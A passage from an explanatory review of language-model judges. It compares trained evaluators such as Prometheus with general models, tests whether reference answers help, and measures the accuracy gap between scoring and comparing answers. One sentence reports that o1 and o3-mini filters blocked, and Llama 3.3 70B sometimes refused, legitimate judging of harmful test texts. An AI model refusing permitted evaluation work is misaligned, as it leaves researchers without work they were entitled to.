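| HaluEval, answers to questions | 47.9% | 48.9% | 72.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 44.5% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 51.0% | 53.4% | 84.5% |
| ToxicChat | 77.1% | 81.2% | 94.5% |

On HaluEval, Prometheus did about as well as chance. Naming the quality to look for didn't improve its results on any of the four tests, which suggests that it made little use of that part of the prompt. All four trained judges also did badly on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. They chose the right answer in 17% to 47% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the set, while GPT-4 chose it in 64% to 77%.

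Huang and colleagues conclude that training on one task turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which works on data like its training data but can no longer follow general instructions. The DeBERTa experiment supports the comparison to a classifier. It is less certain that training caused the loss of general ability, because their main tests compare the trained judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than with the same open models before training. Prometheus may have failed on HaluEval because Llama-2 already couldn't detect made-up information. On Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK, Prometheus's training clearly improved Llama-2-Chat 13B's scoring.

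Prometheus 2 came out after these experiments, but it also did poorly in a later test. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested judges on 534 labeled examples in eight categories, such as harmful behaviour, damage to a brand and factual accuracy. Prometheus 2 7B had a lower F1 score than a Qwen2.5 7B not trained as a judge in every category except personal information. F1 combines the share of a judge's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

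The comparison has three weaknesses. First, Prometheus 2 wasn't trained to give the yes-or-no verdicts the task required, and Biskupski and Kleber suggest that the lack of reference answers may also have hurt it. Second, only one person labeled the examples. Third, Qwen2.5 is newer than Mistral 7B, the model Prometheus 2 is based on. Mistral 7B itself fell short of the F1 of 0.85 that small models needed to stay in the main study, so some of Prometheus 2's weakness may come from its starting model. Whatever the cause, a free general model of the same size did better, which matters more to someone choosing a judge in 2026.

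General models also have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Verma, Saha and colleagues had six general models, from a 20B open model to the strongest closed ones, judge whether AI agents had called the right software tools in the right order. On hard requests without a reference answer, all six reached only 77% to 82% agreement with a rule-based scorer.

### New rubrics for student essays

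Teachers sometimes change what they grade for, and collecting human grades for each new rubric is expensive. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small trained model could grade essays on rubrics it hadn't seen in training. They used 500 essays by American school students, which people had graded from 0 to 4 on six rubrics, each covering one aspect of critical thinking, such as the use of counterarguments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two, and repeated this until each rubric had been tested once.

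In the table, accuracy is the share of grades that match the human grade exactly. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each grade, so rare grades count as much as common ones. Alpha here measures agreement with the human grades.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.2% | 0.222 | 0.251 |
| Trained, new essays | 39.9% | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| Trained, new essays, also predicts traits | 43.6% | 0.403 | 0.363 |
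| Trained, essays seen under other rubrics | 47.0% | 0.431 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 49.2% | 0.410 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 53.2% | 0.450 | 0.476 |

Training on other rubrics clearly helped the model grade essays on new ones. It helped more when the model also predicted six general traits of the essay, such as whether the main claim is explicit, before giving the grade. These traits matter for many rubrics, so learning to predict them may help the model apply what it learned from one rubric to another.

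For a new class with new essays, the relevant macro F1 for Kumar and colleagues' trained model is 0.403, slightly below GPT-5-mini's 0.410. The version they emphasise scored 0.431, which is within 0.019 of GPT-5, but it had seen the test essays during training, with human grades on the four other rubrics. That score is relevant to a teacher who adds a rubric to essays that are already graded. GPT-5 leads on all three measures in either case. The test covers only 100 essays, or 600 grades, so small differences could be noise.

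When the descriptions of each grade were removed from the rubric, leaving only its name and definition, alpha fell from 0.346 to 0.007, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. A small model evidently can't work out the difference between a 2 and a 3 from "effectively addresses counterarguments" alone.

### Trained evaluators or current general models?

General models have kept improving since the Prometheus papers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better of two answers in 95.6% of RewardBench cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 94.0%. M-Prometheus 14B, the largest of the 2025 successors, scored 79.7% in its developers' test.

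The gap is smaller on MT-Bench's human verdicts with ties excluded. Gemini scored 84.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.6%, compared with 79.9% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 72.0% for the larger Prometheus 2 model. Human experts agree with each other about 81% of the time on such pairs, so judges may have little room to improve. These figures come from different papers and measure how well the models compare answers, not how well they score them, but the essay study suggests the same pattern for scores.

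Developers of small trained models argue that other things matter besides accuracy. Kim and colleagues built Prometheus partly for control and privacy. Kumar and colleagues make the same case for schools, where the texts are students' work, and add that a small model is cheaper to run. Training and testing their model took six to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

Control over the model can also determine whether an evaluation is possible. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini from their study because content filters blocked the harmful texts the models were supposed to judge. A model on the user's own computer has no such external filter, but it may still refuse, as the open model Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did.

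These are good arguments for open models, but most of them also apply to general open models, which offer the same control and privacy as specially trained evaluators. Biskupski and Kleber found that Qwen2.5 14B and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed well with human labels. Special training makes most sense for someone who grades many similar texts and has human grades to train on.

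A small trained judge can also share the grading with a larger model. Huang and colleagues had one grade every case, measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to its words, and sent the less confident half to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, with half as many GPT-4 calls. Auto-J improved by a similar amount, but Huang and colleagues didn't try the method with Prometheus. The method saves money but gives up much of the privacy of using only a small judge, because half of the texts still go to an outside company.

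## How much does a reference answer help?

In most tests, a reference answer brings an evaluator's scores closer to human ones. On FLASK, it raised the larger Prometheus 2 model's correlation with human graders from 0.411 to 0.555, and GPT-4's from 0.616 to 0.679. A reference helps most when a task has one right answer, and it can mislead the evaluator when it is wrong, incomplete or only one of many good answers.

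### Comparing instead of solving

Suppose a user asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours, and a chatbot answers 75 km/h. A judge model has to calculate the correct speed to detect the error, unless it is given a reference answer of 72 km/h, in which case it only has to compare the two numbers.

Kim and colleagues argue that including a reference answer in Prometheus's prompt makes grading easier. To grade an answer unaided, a model must work out which qualities matter, estimate what a good answer would be, and compare the actual answer with that estimate. The rubric lists the qualities and the reference answer replaces the estimate, so a small model might be able to grade answers to questions it can't solve.

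In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges wrote their own reference by answering each question before grading someone else's answer to it. They became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but when it was wrong they graded worse than they did without answering first, because they penalised correct answers that disagreed with it.

### Removing the reference

When Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus 7B without reference answers, its correlation with the intended scores on Feedback Bench's new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626. On Vicuna Bench, its correlation with GPT-4's scores fell from 0.457 to 0.349. Removing the rubric or the written feedback lowered the correlation less on both tests.

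Both tests probably exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-4 generated both the references and the scores that count as correct. A reference is an example of an answer that GPT-4 would score highly, so it helps the judge predict GPT-4's scores whether or not people would agree with them.

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues instead measured agreement with human scores, and removed the reference answer only at test time. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

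| Evaluator | FLASK, no reference | FLASK, with reference | BiGGen Bench, no reference | BiGGen Bench, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.331 | 0.377 | 0.305 | 0.310 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | 0.377 | 0.420 | 0.320 | 0.322 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.354 | 0.450 | 0.236 | 0.252 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.425 | 0.545 | 0.403 | 0.455 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.411 | 0.555 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
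| GPT-4 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.554 | 0.599 |

The gains on FLASK are uncertain for the first three models in the table above. The paper's own comparison gives their correlations with a reference as 0.374, 0.386 and 0.374. It labels these as Pearson correlations, but they are identical to the models' Spearman correlations elsewhere in the paper. The table therefore uses the Pearson figures from the main results. If the figures without a reference are also Spearman correlations, the three models gained only 0.009 to 0.043.

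The Prometheus 2 models gained the most from a reference answer on FLASK. Kim and colleagues suggest that training with references teaches a model to base its judgments on them. Mixtral's results on FLASK fit this explanation, since training raised its correlation by 0.135 when it had a reference but by only about 0.03 when it didn't. But on BiGGen Bench, training added about 0.10 even without a reference, so it did more than teach the model to use references.

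Someone who uses Prometheus 2 without references should not expect its published accuracy. On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 model scores 0.411 without a reference, lower than the 0.449 the first Prometheus 13B scores with one. Writing references takes time, but Kim and colleagues still advise it.

In the Prometheus 2 paper's main results, the scoring tests supply a reference answer but the tests on human-labelled pairs don't, so any difference between the two sets of results reflects both the format and the reference. The paper's test of both formats on the same pairs is a fairer comparison, but there the model scores without the references it always had in training.

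### Planted errors: the FBI study

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well judges notice errors when they score an answer alone, compare two answers, or score with a reference. For the test, called FBI, GPT-4-Turbo answered about 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers to introduce 22 kinds of error, such as a wrong date, a missing fact, a spelling mistake or a faulty formula. Graduate students checked every altered answer. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain an error that should lower the score, and the other 516 have harmless changes, such as a paraphrase that keeps all the facts.

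The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, missed each type of error. The last column shows how often it treated a harmless change as harmless.

| Format and prompt | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Scoring, with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Scoring, with rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
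| Scoring, with named quality and rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 97% |
| Comparing, with explanation | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 74% |
| Comparing, with named quality and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Scoring, with reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

On factual errors, the miss rate falls from 54% for plain scoring to 42% for the best comparison prompt and 11% with a reference. However, each format had its own definition of a miss:

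- In plain scoring, the judge scored the original and the altered answer separately, and missed the error if the altered answer's score was no lower.
- In comparison, it saw both answers twice, in both orders, and missed the error unless it chose the original both times.
- With a reference, it scored only the altered answer, and missed the error if it gave full marks, a 10 out of 10.

The comparison test is strict and counts a verdict as a miss if it changes with the order of the answers. With the best prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 198 factual errors. Its verdict changed with the order in 128 of those cases, and it consistently preferred the altered answer in only two.

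The test with a reference is lenient, because a judge that never gives a 10 would be counted as catching every error. Llama 3 70B seemed to be the best judge, missing only 1% of factual errors and at most 5% of any type, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes. Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of its grades and concluded that it rarely gives a perfect score when it has a reference, even to very good answers.

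One way to correct for a judge's strictness is to subtract its miss rate from the share of harmless changes it accepts. A judge that took off marks at random would get about zero. For factual errors, GPT-4-Turbo gets 17 points with plain scoring and 52 with a reference, so the reference helps a great deal even after this correction. Llama 3 70B gets only 12 with a reference. The correction is rough because the harmless changes aren't split by type of task.

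Even so, 11% is probably close to the best case. The reference was the unaltered original, so it differed from the judged answer only in one planted change. A real chatbot's answer differs from the reference in almost every sentence, and most of those differences don't matter.

GPT-4-Turbo was also much better at noticing contradictions than omissions. With a reference, it never gave full marks to an answer that reversed a fact, but it gave full marks to 52% of answers with an important fact missing and 80% of those that ignored a required order. Each sentence in an answer with either of the last two errors may still agree with the reference.

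### Why the rubric prompts did worse

On all four types of task, GPT-4-Turbo missed more errors when it was given a rubric than when it just scored the answer and explained the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make an evaluation more thorough without helping the judge find subtle errors.

The scale probably explains part of the result. The rubric prompts used scores from 1 to 3, so the smallest penalty was half of the range. A judge might well detect a wrong date and still give a 3. With the prompt that combined a named quality and a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo's explanations mentioned 78 of the 369 factual errors that hadn't lowered its score, compared with 21 of 260 for plain scoring. However, widening the scale to five points improved the results only slightly.

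With the rubric prompts, the judge also accepted nearly all of the harmless changes. After the same correction for strictness, the simple rubric prompt gets 23 points on factual errors, slightly more than the 17 for plain scoring. The rubric seems to have made the judge less likely to change a score, whatever the reason, rather than worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Prometheus 2 on the same errors

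Prometheus 2 scored the altered answers from 1 to 5, also with the original as the reference. The table shows how often it gave full marks to an answer with an error. The last row counts both 9 and 10 as full marks for GPT-4-Turbo, because a five-point scale can't express a deduction as small as one point out of ten.

| Judge, with reference | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
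| Prometheus 2, general rubric | 41% | 46% | 46% | 18% |
| Prometheus 2, task-specific rubric | 51% | 62% | 53% | 12% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, only 10 is full marks | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 9 or 10 is full marks | 66% | 33% | 65% | 11% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that Prometheus 2 does worse than general models. The recount makes this less clear, because in it GPT-4-Turbo misses more errors in writing and instruction following than Prometheus 2 does. For example, GPT-4-Turbo took only one point off 72 of the 100 answers with spelling mistakes. It still does better than Prometheus 2 on facts.

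The harmless changes are a more serious problem for Prometheus 2. It gave full marks to only 38% of the answers with harmless changes, but to 44% of the answers with errors when it used the task-specific rubrics, so its deductions had little to do with whether an answer contained errors. Although Prometheus 2 was built to follow specific rubrics, it missed more errors with them than with the general rubric on everything except reasoning.

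### Real students' solutions

A correct reference doesn't guarantee good grading. For RealMath-Eval, the test on high-school exam answers, Mao and colleagues gave each judge the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with marks for each step. The best judge, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's mark exactly on 37.9% of the students' answers. Depending on the judge, 26% to 49% of the marks were wrong by two points or more. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, 82% of the marks matched exactly and none differed by two points.

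The study includes no test without the reference, so it can't show how much the reference helped. But Mao and colleagues point out that current models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, so the judges could probably have worked out most of the solutions themselves. The hard part was deciding how many marks a partly wrong solution deserved.

Among 64 answers that Google's Gemini 3 Pro misgraded by at least two points, 26 involved disagreement about how serious an error was. In these cases, Gemini often gave credit for the steps after a miscalculation when the rubric didn't allow it. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, which Gemini tended to overlook, and 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout.

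Simple remedies didn't work. Telling Gemini to verify the solution before grading raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Showing the judges two marked answers to the same problem left both Gemini and Qwen below 40% exact agreement. Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 badly graded answers in a tidier style, but Gemini was still wrong by at least two points on 64 of them. Since the judges did better on language models' imitations of student answers, references may look more useful in tests on synthetic answers than they are in a classroom.

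### Wrong and incomplete references

Judges don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. Half the answers matched the wrong reference and half matched the original, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

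On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong reference, which judges often marked as incorrect. It hardly fell when Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that the judge already treated as correct. The judges could follow the instructions, but they relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

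Ignoring the reference is harmful when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example about who holds an office. It may seem sensible when the reference is absurd, and plausible wrong references did cause smaller drops than absurd ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step, showing it examples and giving it more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that more capable models don't avoid this problem, because larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones. Reasoning models did better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and on the science questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

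A judge that follows an incomplete reference will reject correct answers that the reference leaves out. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that checked 624 answers against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

Retrieved facts corrected much of this. On 26 answers that the dataset labeled wrong but human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

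### Tasks with many good answers

Most writing tasks have no complete list of correct answers. In the earlier example of a request for Friday off, the reference email mentions a family matter and a colleague who will take calls. An email that mentions a dental appointment could be just as good, but a judge that scores by similarity to the reference might mark it down.

References can still help with such tasks if the prompt explains how to use them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models compare pairs of answers from five human-labelled datasets. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. The table shows the judges' average accuracy with prompts adapted from the LLMBar benchmark and with the team's own prompts.

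| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, basic | none | 72.3% |
| LLMBar, with reference | written by the judge | 73.3% |
| LLMBar, with reference | written by GPT-4o for most datasets | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, basic | none | 73.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, choose the closer match | written by GPT-4o for most datasets | 77.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, detailed guidance | written by GPT-4o for most datasets | 79.1% |

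Adding a reference answer to the LLMBar prompt helped little, even when a stronger model wrote the answer. A detailed prompt that told the judge to check facts against the reference and use it as an example of a successful answer raised accuracy by 5.4 points over the team's own prompt without a reference. It also raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of cases.

The benefit varied between datasets. On MT-Bench, the detailed prompt with a reference scored 76.7%, while another prompt without one scored 76.5%. The detailed prompt also includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so the judge could penalise an answer for a useful addition. These figures are for pairwise comparison, but Shi and colleagues report that references also improved single-answer scoring.

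A reference can do harm when a judge grades summaries. A reference summary shows one acceptable selection of facts, but the judge needs the original article to tell whether some other fact is true. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that looked for errors in summaries had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad cases) of 0.552 with a reference summary and 0.565 with no supporting material. Giving it the article raised its precision (the share of reported errors that were real), but adding the reference beside the article removed 82% of that gain, because the judge relied on the reference instead. On questions with a single answer, the reference worked better than background material (0.919 compared with 0.852).

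### Checking final answers

Reference answers are most useful when the judge only has to decide whether an answer is correct. Developers use reference-based checkers to score benchmark answers and to reward models during training. Simple checkers apply fixed rules, such as testing whether two formulas are equal, and others use a language model to judge whether the answer is equivalent to the reference.

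Deciding whether an answer matches the reference can be hard. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in exact mathematics but may both be acceptable in an applied problem. Their system collects a checker's recurring mistakes on 5,000 examples and turns them into small programs where possible. Each program can accept an answer, reject it or abstain, and GPT-5.4-Mini decides when they all abstain.

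The table shows average accuracy on three of the tests that Zhao and colleagues used, those for which every checker has a result.

| Checker | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | identical text | 56.0% |
| Math-Verify | fixed rules | 67.8% |
| xVerify 8B | trained model | 85.1% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | trained model | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | general model | 91.1% |
| CoSineVerifier 4B | trained model that runs calculations | 92.7% |
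| AutoVerifier | programs and GPT-5.4-Mini | 93.0% |

Both leading checkers use programs for part of the work. On these tests, AutoVerifier leads the much smaller CoSineVerifier by only 0.3 points, though Zhao and colleagues say it wins by a large margin. The programs also save money by reducing calls to GPT-5.4-Mini by 32%.

General models do well at checking answers against a reference, even without special training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares Math-Verify and 13 model-based checkers on 168 difficult cases, and recommends a general model over a specially trained one for rewarding models in training. The choice of checker affects what the trained model learns. In *CoSineVerifier* (2025), models trained with rewards from Math-Verify did worse on competition mathematics than models trained the same way with rewards from CoSineVerifier.

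Matching the reference doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning. A solution to the train problem that contains two mistakes but still arrives at 72 km/h would pass a checker that compares only the final answer.

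## How large is the accuracy gap between scoring and comparing?

For the 2024 Prometheus 2 paper, Kim and colleagues had five evaluators judge the same pairs of answers in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two. All five agreed with people more often when comparing, by margins ranging from less than half a point to 29 points. Most tests of newer models also find a gap, often of 4 to 12 points. However, averaging many scores nearly closed the gap in one study, and another study found no consistent difference.

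### Five evaluators on the same pairs

The test used the human-labelled pairs from HHH Alignment, MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval. The table shows the share of pairs on which each evaluator agreed with people. In the scoring columns, the evaluator scores each answer separately, the answer with the higher score counts as its preference, and a tie counts as an error.

| Evaluator | HHH Alignment, scoring | HHH Alignment, comparing | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparing | Auto-J Eval, scoring | Auto-J Eval, comparing |
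|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B | 46.6% | 75.6% | 48.1% | 69.1% | 47.4% | 76.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.2% | 74.7% | 63.2% | 70.8% | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 81.4% | 85.5% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 83.7% | 91.0% | 68.0% | 79.9% | 54.3% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.6% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 77.6% | 61.0% | 82.9% |

Comparing is more accurate than scoring in all 15 cases. Auto-J has the largest average gap, at 26 points, perhaps because its training data had more than three times as many pairs as single answers. Its scoring accuracy is under 50%, but that isn't necessarily worse than chance. An evaluator that scored answers at random from 1 to 5 would get only 40% under this rule, because a fifth of its pairs would tie.

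Ties can't explain the whole gap for GPT-4 on Auto-J Eval. Even if all its scoring errors there were ties, settling each one by coin toss would raise its scoring accuracy only to about 77%, still six points below its accuracy at comparing. By the same calculation, ties could explain the whole gap for the two Prometheus 2 models.

### Small gaps and weak comparing

Kim and colleagues conclude from the smaller gaps of the Prometheus 2 models that they are robust across formats. But a gap can be small either because a model scores well or because it compares badly. Averaging accuracy across the three test sets helps to show which explanation applies.

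| Evaluator | Average, scoring | Average, comparing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 68.5% | 73.5% | 5.0 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 69.9% | 79.2% | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 68.7% | 84.7% | 16.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4% | 85.0% | 15.6 |

All four models score single answers about equally well, within 1.5 points of each other. Nearly all of the difference in their gaps comes from how well they compare pairs of answers. The 7B model has the smallest gap because it is the worst of the four at comparing. A user who wants to pick the better of two answers would still do best with GPT-4 or Claude, despite their larger gaps.

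On Auto-J Eval, both versions of Prometheus 2 beat GPT-4 and Claude at scoring, a strength the averages don't show. The smaller version leads GPT-4 by nearly 14 points. On HHH Alignment the order is reversed, so which model scores best depends heavily on the test set.

Some of the gaps are also too small to trust. HHH Alignment has only 221 pairs, so an accuracy of around 80% has a margin of error of about five points. The 7B model's gap on that set is a single pair, 165 correct against 164. The 8x7B model's gap is nine pairs, which would be statistically significant only if exactly one format was right on 21 or fewer pairs. Auto-J Eval has 1,019 pairs after excluding those that humans judged a draw. The smallest gap on that set, the 7B model's, is 71 pairs, which is too large to attribute to chance.

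The near-zero gap may also depend on the merging method. The linear merge scored four points higher than the DARE-Linear model in the table when comparing answers on HHH Alignment, so its gap might well have been several points.

### Scoring again until one answer wins

The first Prometheus could only score answers, so for the 2023 paper Kim and colleagues needed another way to break ties on HHH Alignment. They ran the evaluator at a temperature of 1.0, so its scores varied between runs, and repeated the scoring until one answer came out ahead. They gave it no reference answers because they wanted to see whether it could work as a reward model.

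With this method, Prometheus 13B agreed with people on 79.2% of the pairs and Prometheus 7B on 80.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 78.7%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 88.7%. Prometheus also beat two open reward models trained on preferences, which reached 76.0% and 58.8%. Learning to score single answers evidently helped it predict which of two answers people prefer, although the 13B version beat the better reward model by only seven pairs.

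These figures can't be compared with those from the 2024 test, because repeating the scoring removes ties, which the 2024 test counts as errors. The difference can be large. Suppose an evaluator gives each of two emails either a 4 or a 3, and gives a 4 to the better email in 70% of runs and to the worse one in 40%. If it scores each email once, the better one wins 42% of the time, the worse one wins 12% of the time, and they tie 46% of the time. Its expected accuracy would be 42% by the 2024 method, but 42/(42 + 12), or 78%, if it rescored both emails until one won.

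GPT-4's scoring accuracy on HHH Alignment was five points higher in the first paper than in the second, as expected from their different rules for ties. But the papers also used different versions of GPT-4, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues warn that their 2023 method isn't entirely fair to models that rank answers directly.

The first paper's results on MT-Bench's human verdicts need similar care. A tie could be a correct answer, so the team didn't repeat the scoring. Prometheus 13B got 57.7% and GPT-4 got 63.9%, but random guessing would get only 34.3%.

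### J1: the same training for both formats

The evaluators in the Prometheus 2 test had learned to score and to compare from different data, or had no special training in either. A fairer test would train both kinds of judge on the same data. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta did this in *J1* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a comparing judge and a scoring judge from each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs.

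The comparing judge earned a reward when it chose the better answer. The scoring judge scored the two answers separately from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place, and earned a reward when the better answer got the higher score, so it never had to match a particular number. The table shows accuracy on PPE, a benchmark with about 10,200 pairs of answers that people compared and 12,700 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. For the last two columns, the scoring judge averaged 32 scores for each answer and the comparing judge combined 32 verdicts.

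| Judge | Scoring, one run | Comparing, one run | Scoring, 32 runs | Comparing, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 54.5% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| J1 70B | 57.8% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.4% |

With one run, comparing answers is more accurate than scoring them by 5.3 points for the small judge and 11.8 points for the large one. With 32 runs, the gap shrinks to less than a point. The scoring judges therefore have most of the information they need to pick the better answer, but a single score doesn't reliably reflect it. On the human preferences, averaging the scores raises the 70B judge's accuracy to 65.1%, from 50.6% with one score.

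Averaging several scores seems to help largely because averages rarely tie. When the 70B judge scored each answer once, it gave equal scores to 13.7% of the pairs with an objectively correct answer. Half credit for those ties would reduce its accuracy gap from 7.9 points to about one.

Scoring each of two answers 32 times takes 64 calls to the model, and for the 70B judge it is only 0.4 points more accurate than comparing them once.

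### Scoring ahead on a stricter test

Scoring does better on another measure that Whitehouse and colleagues report, which counts a comparison as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, A before B and B before A. On PPE's objective pairs, the scoring judges got 53.8% at 8B and 65.0% at 70B, while the best comparing judges got 43.9% and 61.2%. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs written by GPT-4o, scoring got 57.7% and comparing got 45.4% at 8B, and both got 60.0% at 70B.

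The stricter measure shows how often position affects a pairwise judge, but it makes the test harder only for pairwise judges. A pairwise judge that guessed at random would get both orders right 25% of the time, whereas a judge that gave random scores with few ties would be right almost 50% of the time. The result is a good reason to distrust a comparison made in only one order, but it doesn't show that scoring extracts more information about quality.

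### Is the number or the missing rival to blame?

A judge that scores answers gives a number instead of a verdict, and it sees one answer instead of two. Whitehouse and colleagues separated these differences by training another 8B judge that sees both answers and scores each one. It was right on 60.7% of PPE's human preferences and 59.7% of the objective pairs, compared with 60.3% and 59.2% for the judge that gives a verdict. Giving scores therefore did not reduce accuracy when the judge could see both answers. Its scores for good and bad answers were also further apart than those of the judge that saw one answer at a time.

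*MENLO* (2025) found the same with models that had no such training. The models graded how native-like answers were in 47 languages, always with a detailed five-point rubric. Their preferences matched human ones more often when they graded two answers side by side than when they graded each alone, with gains of up to 18.0%.

*MENLO* also tested whether graded examples could replace the second answer as a point of comparison, by adding three to the prompt for single answers. The examples made the grades more accurate but hardly improved the preferences, which remained an average of 15.1% behind side-by-side grading. Although the rubric describes what each grade means, another answer to the same question seems to help in a way that the rubric and a few unrelated examples don't. For the Friday email, a judge might rate "may I take this Friday off?" as perfectly polite on its own, but less so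 beside a draft that also gives a reason and offers to arrange cover.

### A stronger judge that scores worse

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found a wider gap in the more capable of two Google Gemini models. The study is about training software agents from comparisons alone, and it includes a test of whether language models are better at comparing outcomes or at scoring them.

The judges read 2,046 short descriptions of a spacecraft's progress in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a program tries to land the craft on a pad. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked small groups, and compared some descriptions in pairs. The table shows how often their judgments of which outcome was better matched the simulation's reward. Ties count as half right, so this test is more lenient toward scoring than the Prometheus 2 test.

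| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger model, ranked 1.4 points more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored 1.8 points less accurately, so the advantage of ranking over scoring grew from 7.2 points with Flash-Lite to 10.5 with Flash. Yu traces this to Flash's extreme scores. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied. It could also declare ties when ranking, but did so for only 2.7% of pairs.

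Ties explain only part of the gap. The figures in the table imply that Flash was right on about 61% of the pairs to which it gave different scores, which is below the 65.7% it achieved when ranking all the pairs, including the close ones.

The evidence that the stronger judge scores worse is weak, since it comes from two models in one family and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.2 to 3.3 points. The gap between the formats is much better supported. Ranking or comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when the outcomes clearly differed, although every format was close to chance when they were nearly equal.

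The correct answers in this test come from a reward formula, not from people. Under this formula, for example, a craft standing motionless on both legs gets no landing bonus if its engines are still firing slightly. The judges had only been told that the craft should come to rest on the pad, so some of their "errors" were reasonable. This lowers the accuracy figures, but there is no obvious reason it would lower them more for scoring than for comparing.

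The other tests give some support to the idea that stronger judges have larger gaps. With one run, J1's gap was larger at 70B than at 8B, and GPT-4 and Claude had larger gaps than Prometheus 2. In each case, the stronger judge was much better at comparing but at most slightly better at scoring.

### Eleven open models, with and without references

Shi and colleagues ran a broader test. In their main experiments on reference answers, 11 open models compared answers in pairs. They also had the same models score each answer from 1 to 5, and treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of human-labelled pairs. The columns without references use basic prompts adapted from LLMBar, and the others use the team's detailed reference prompts.

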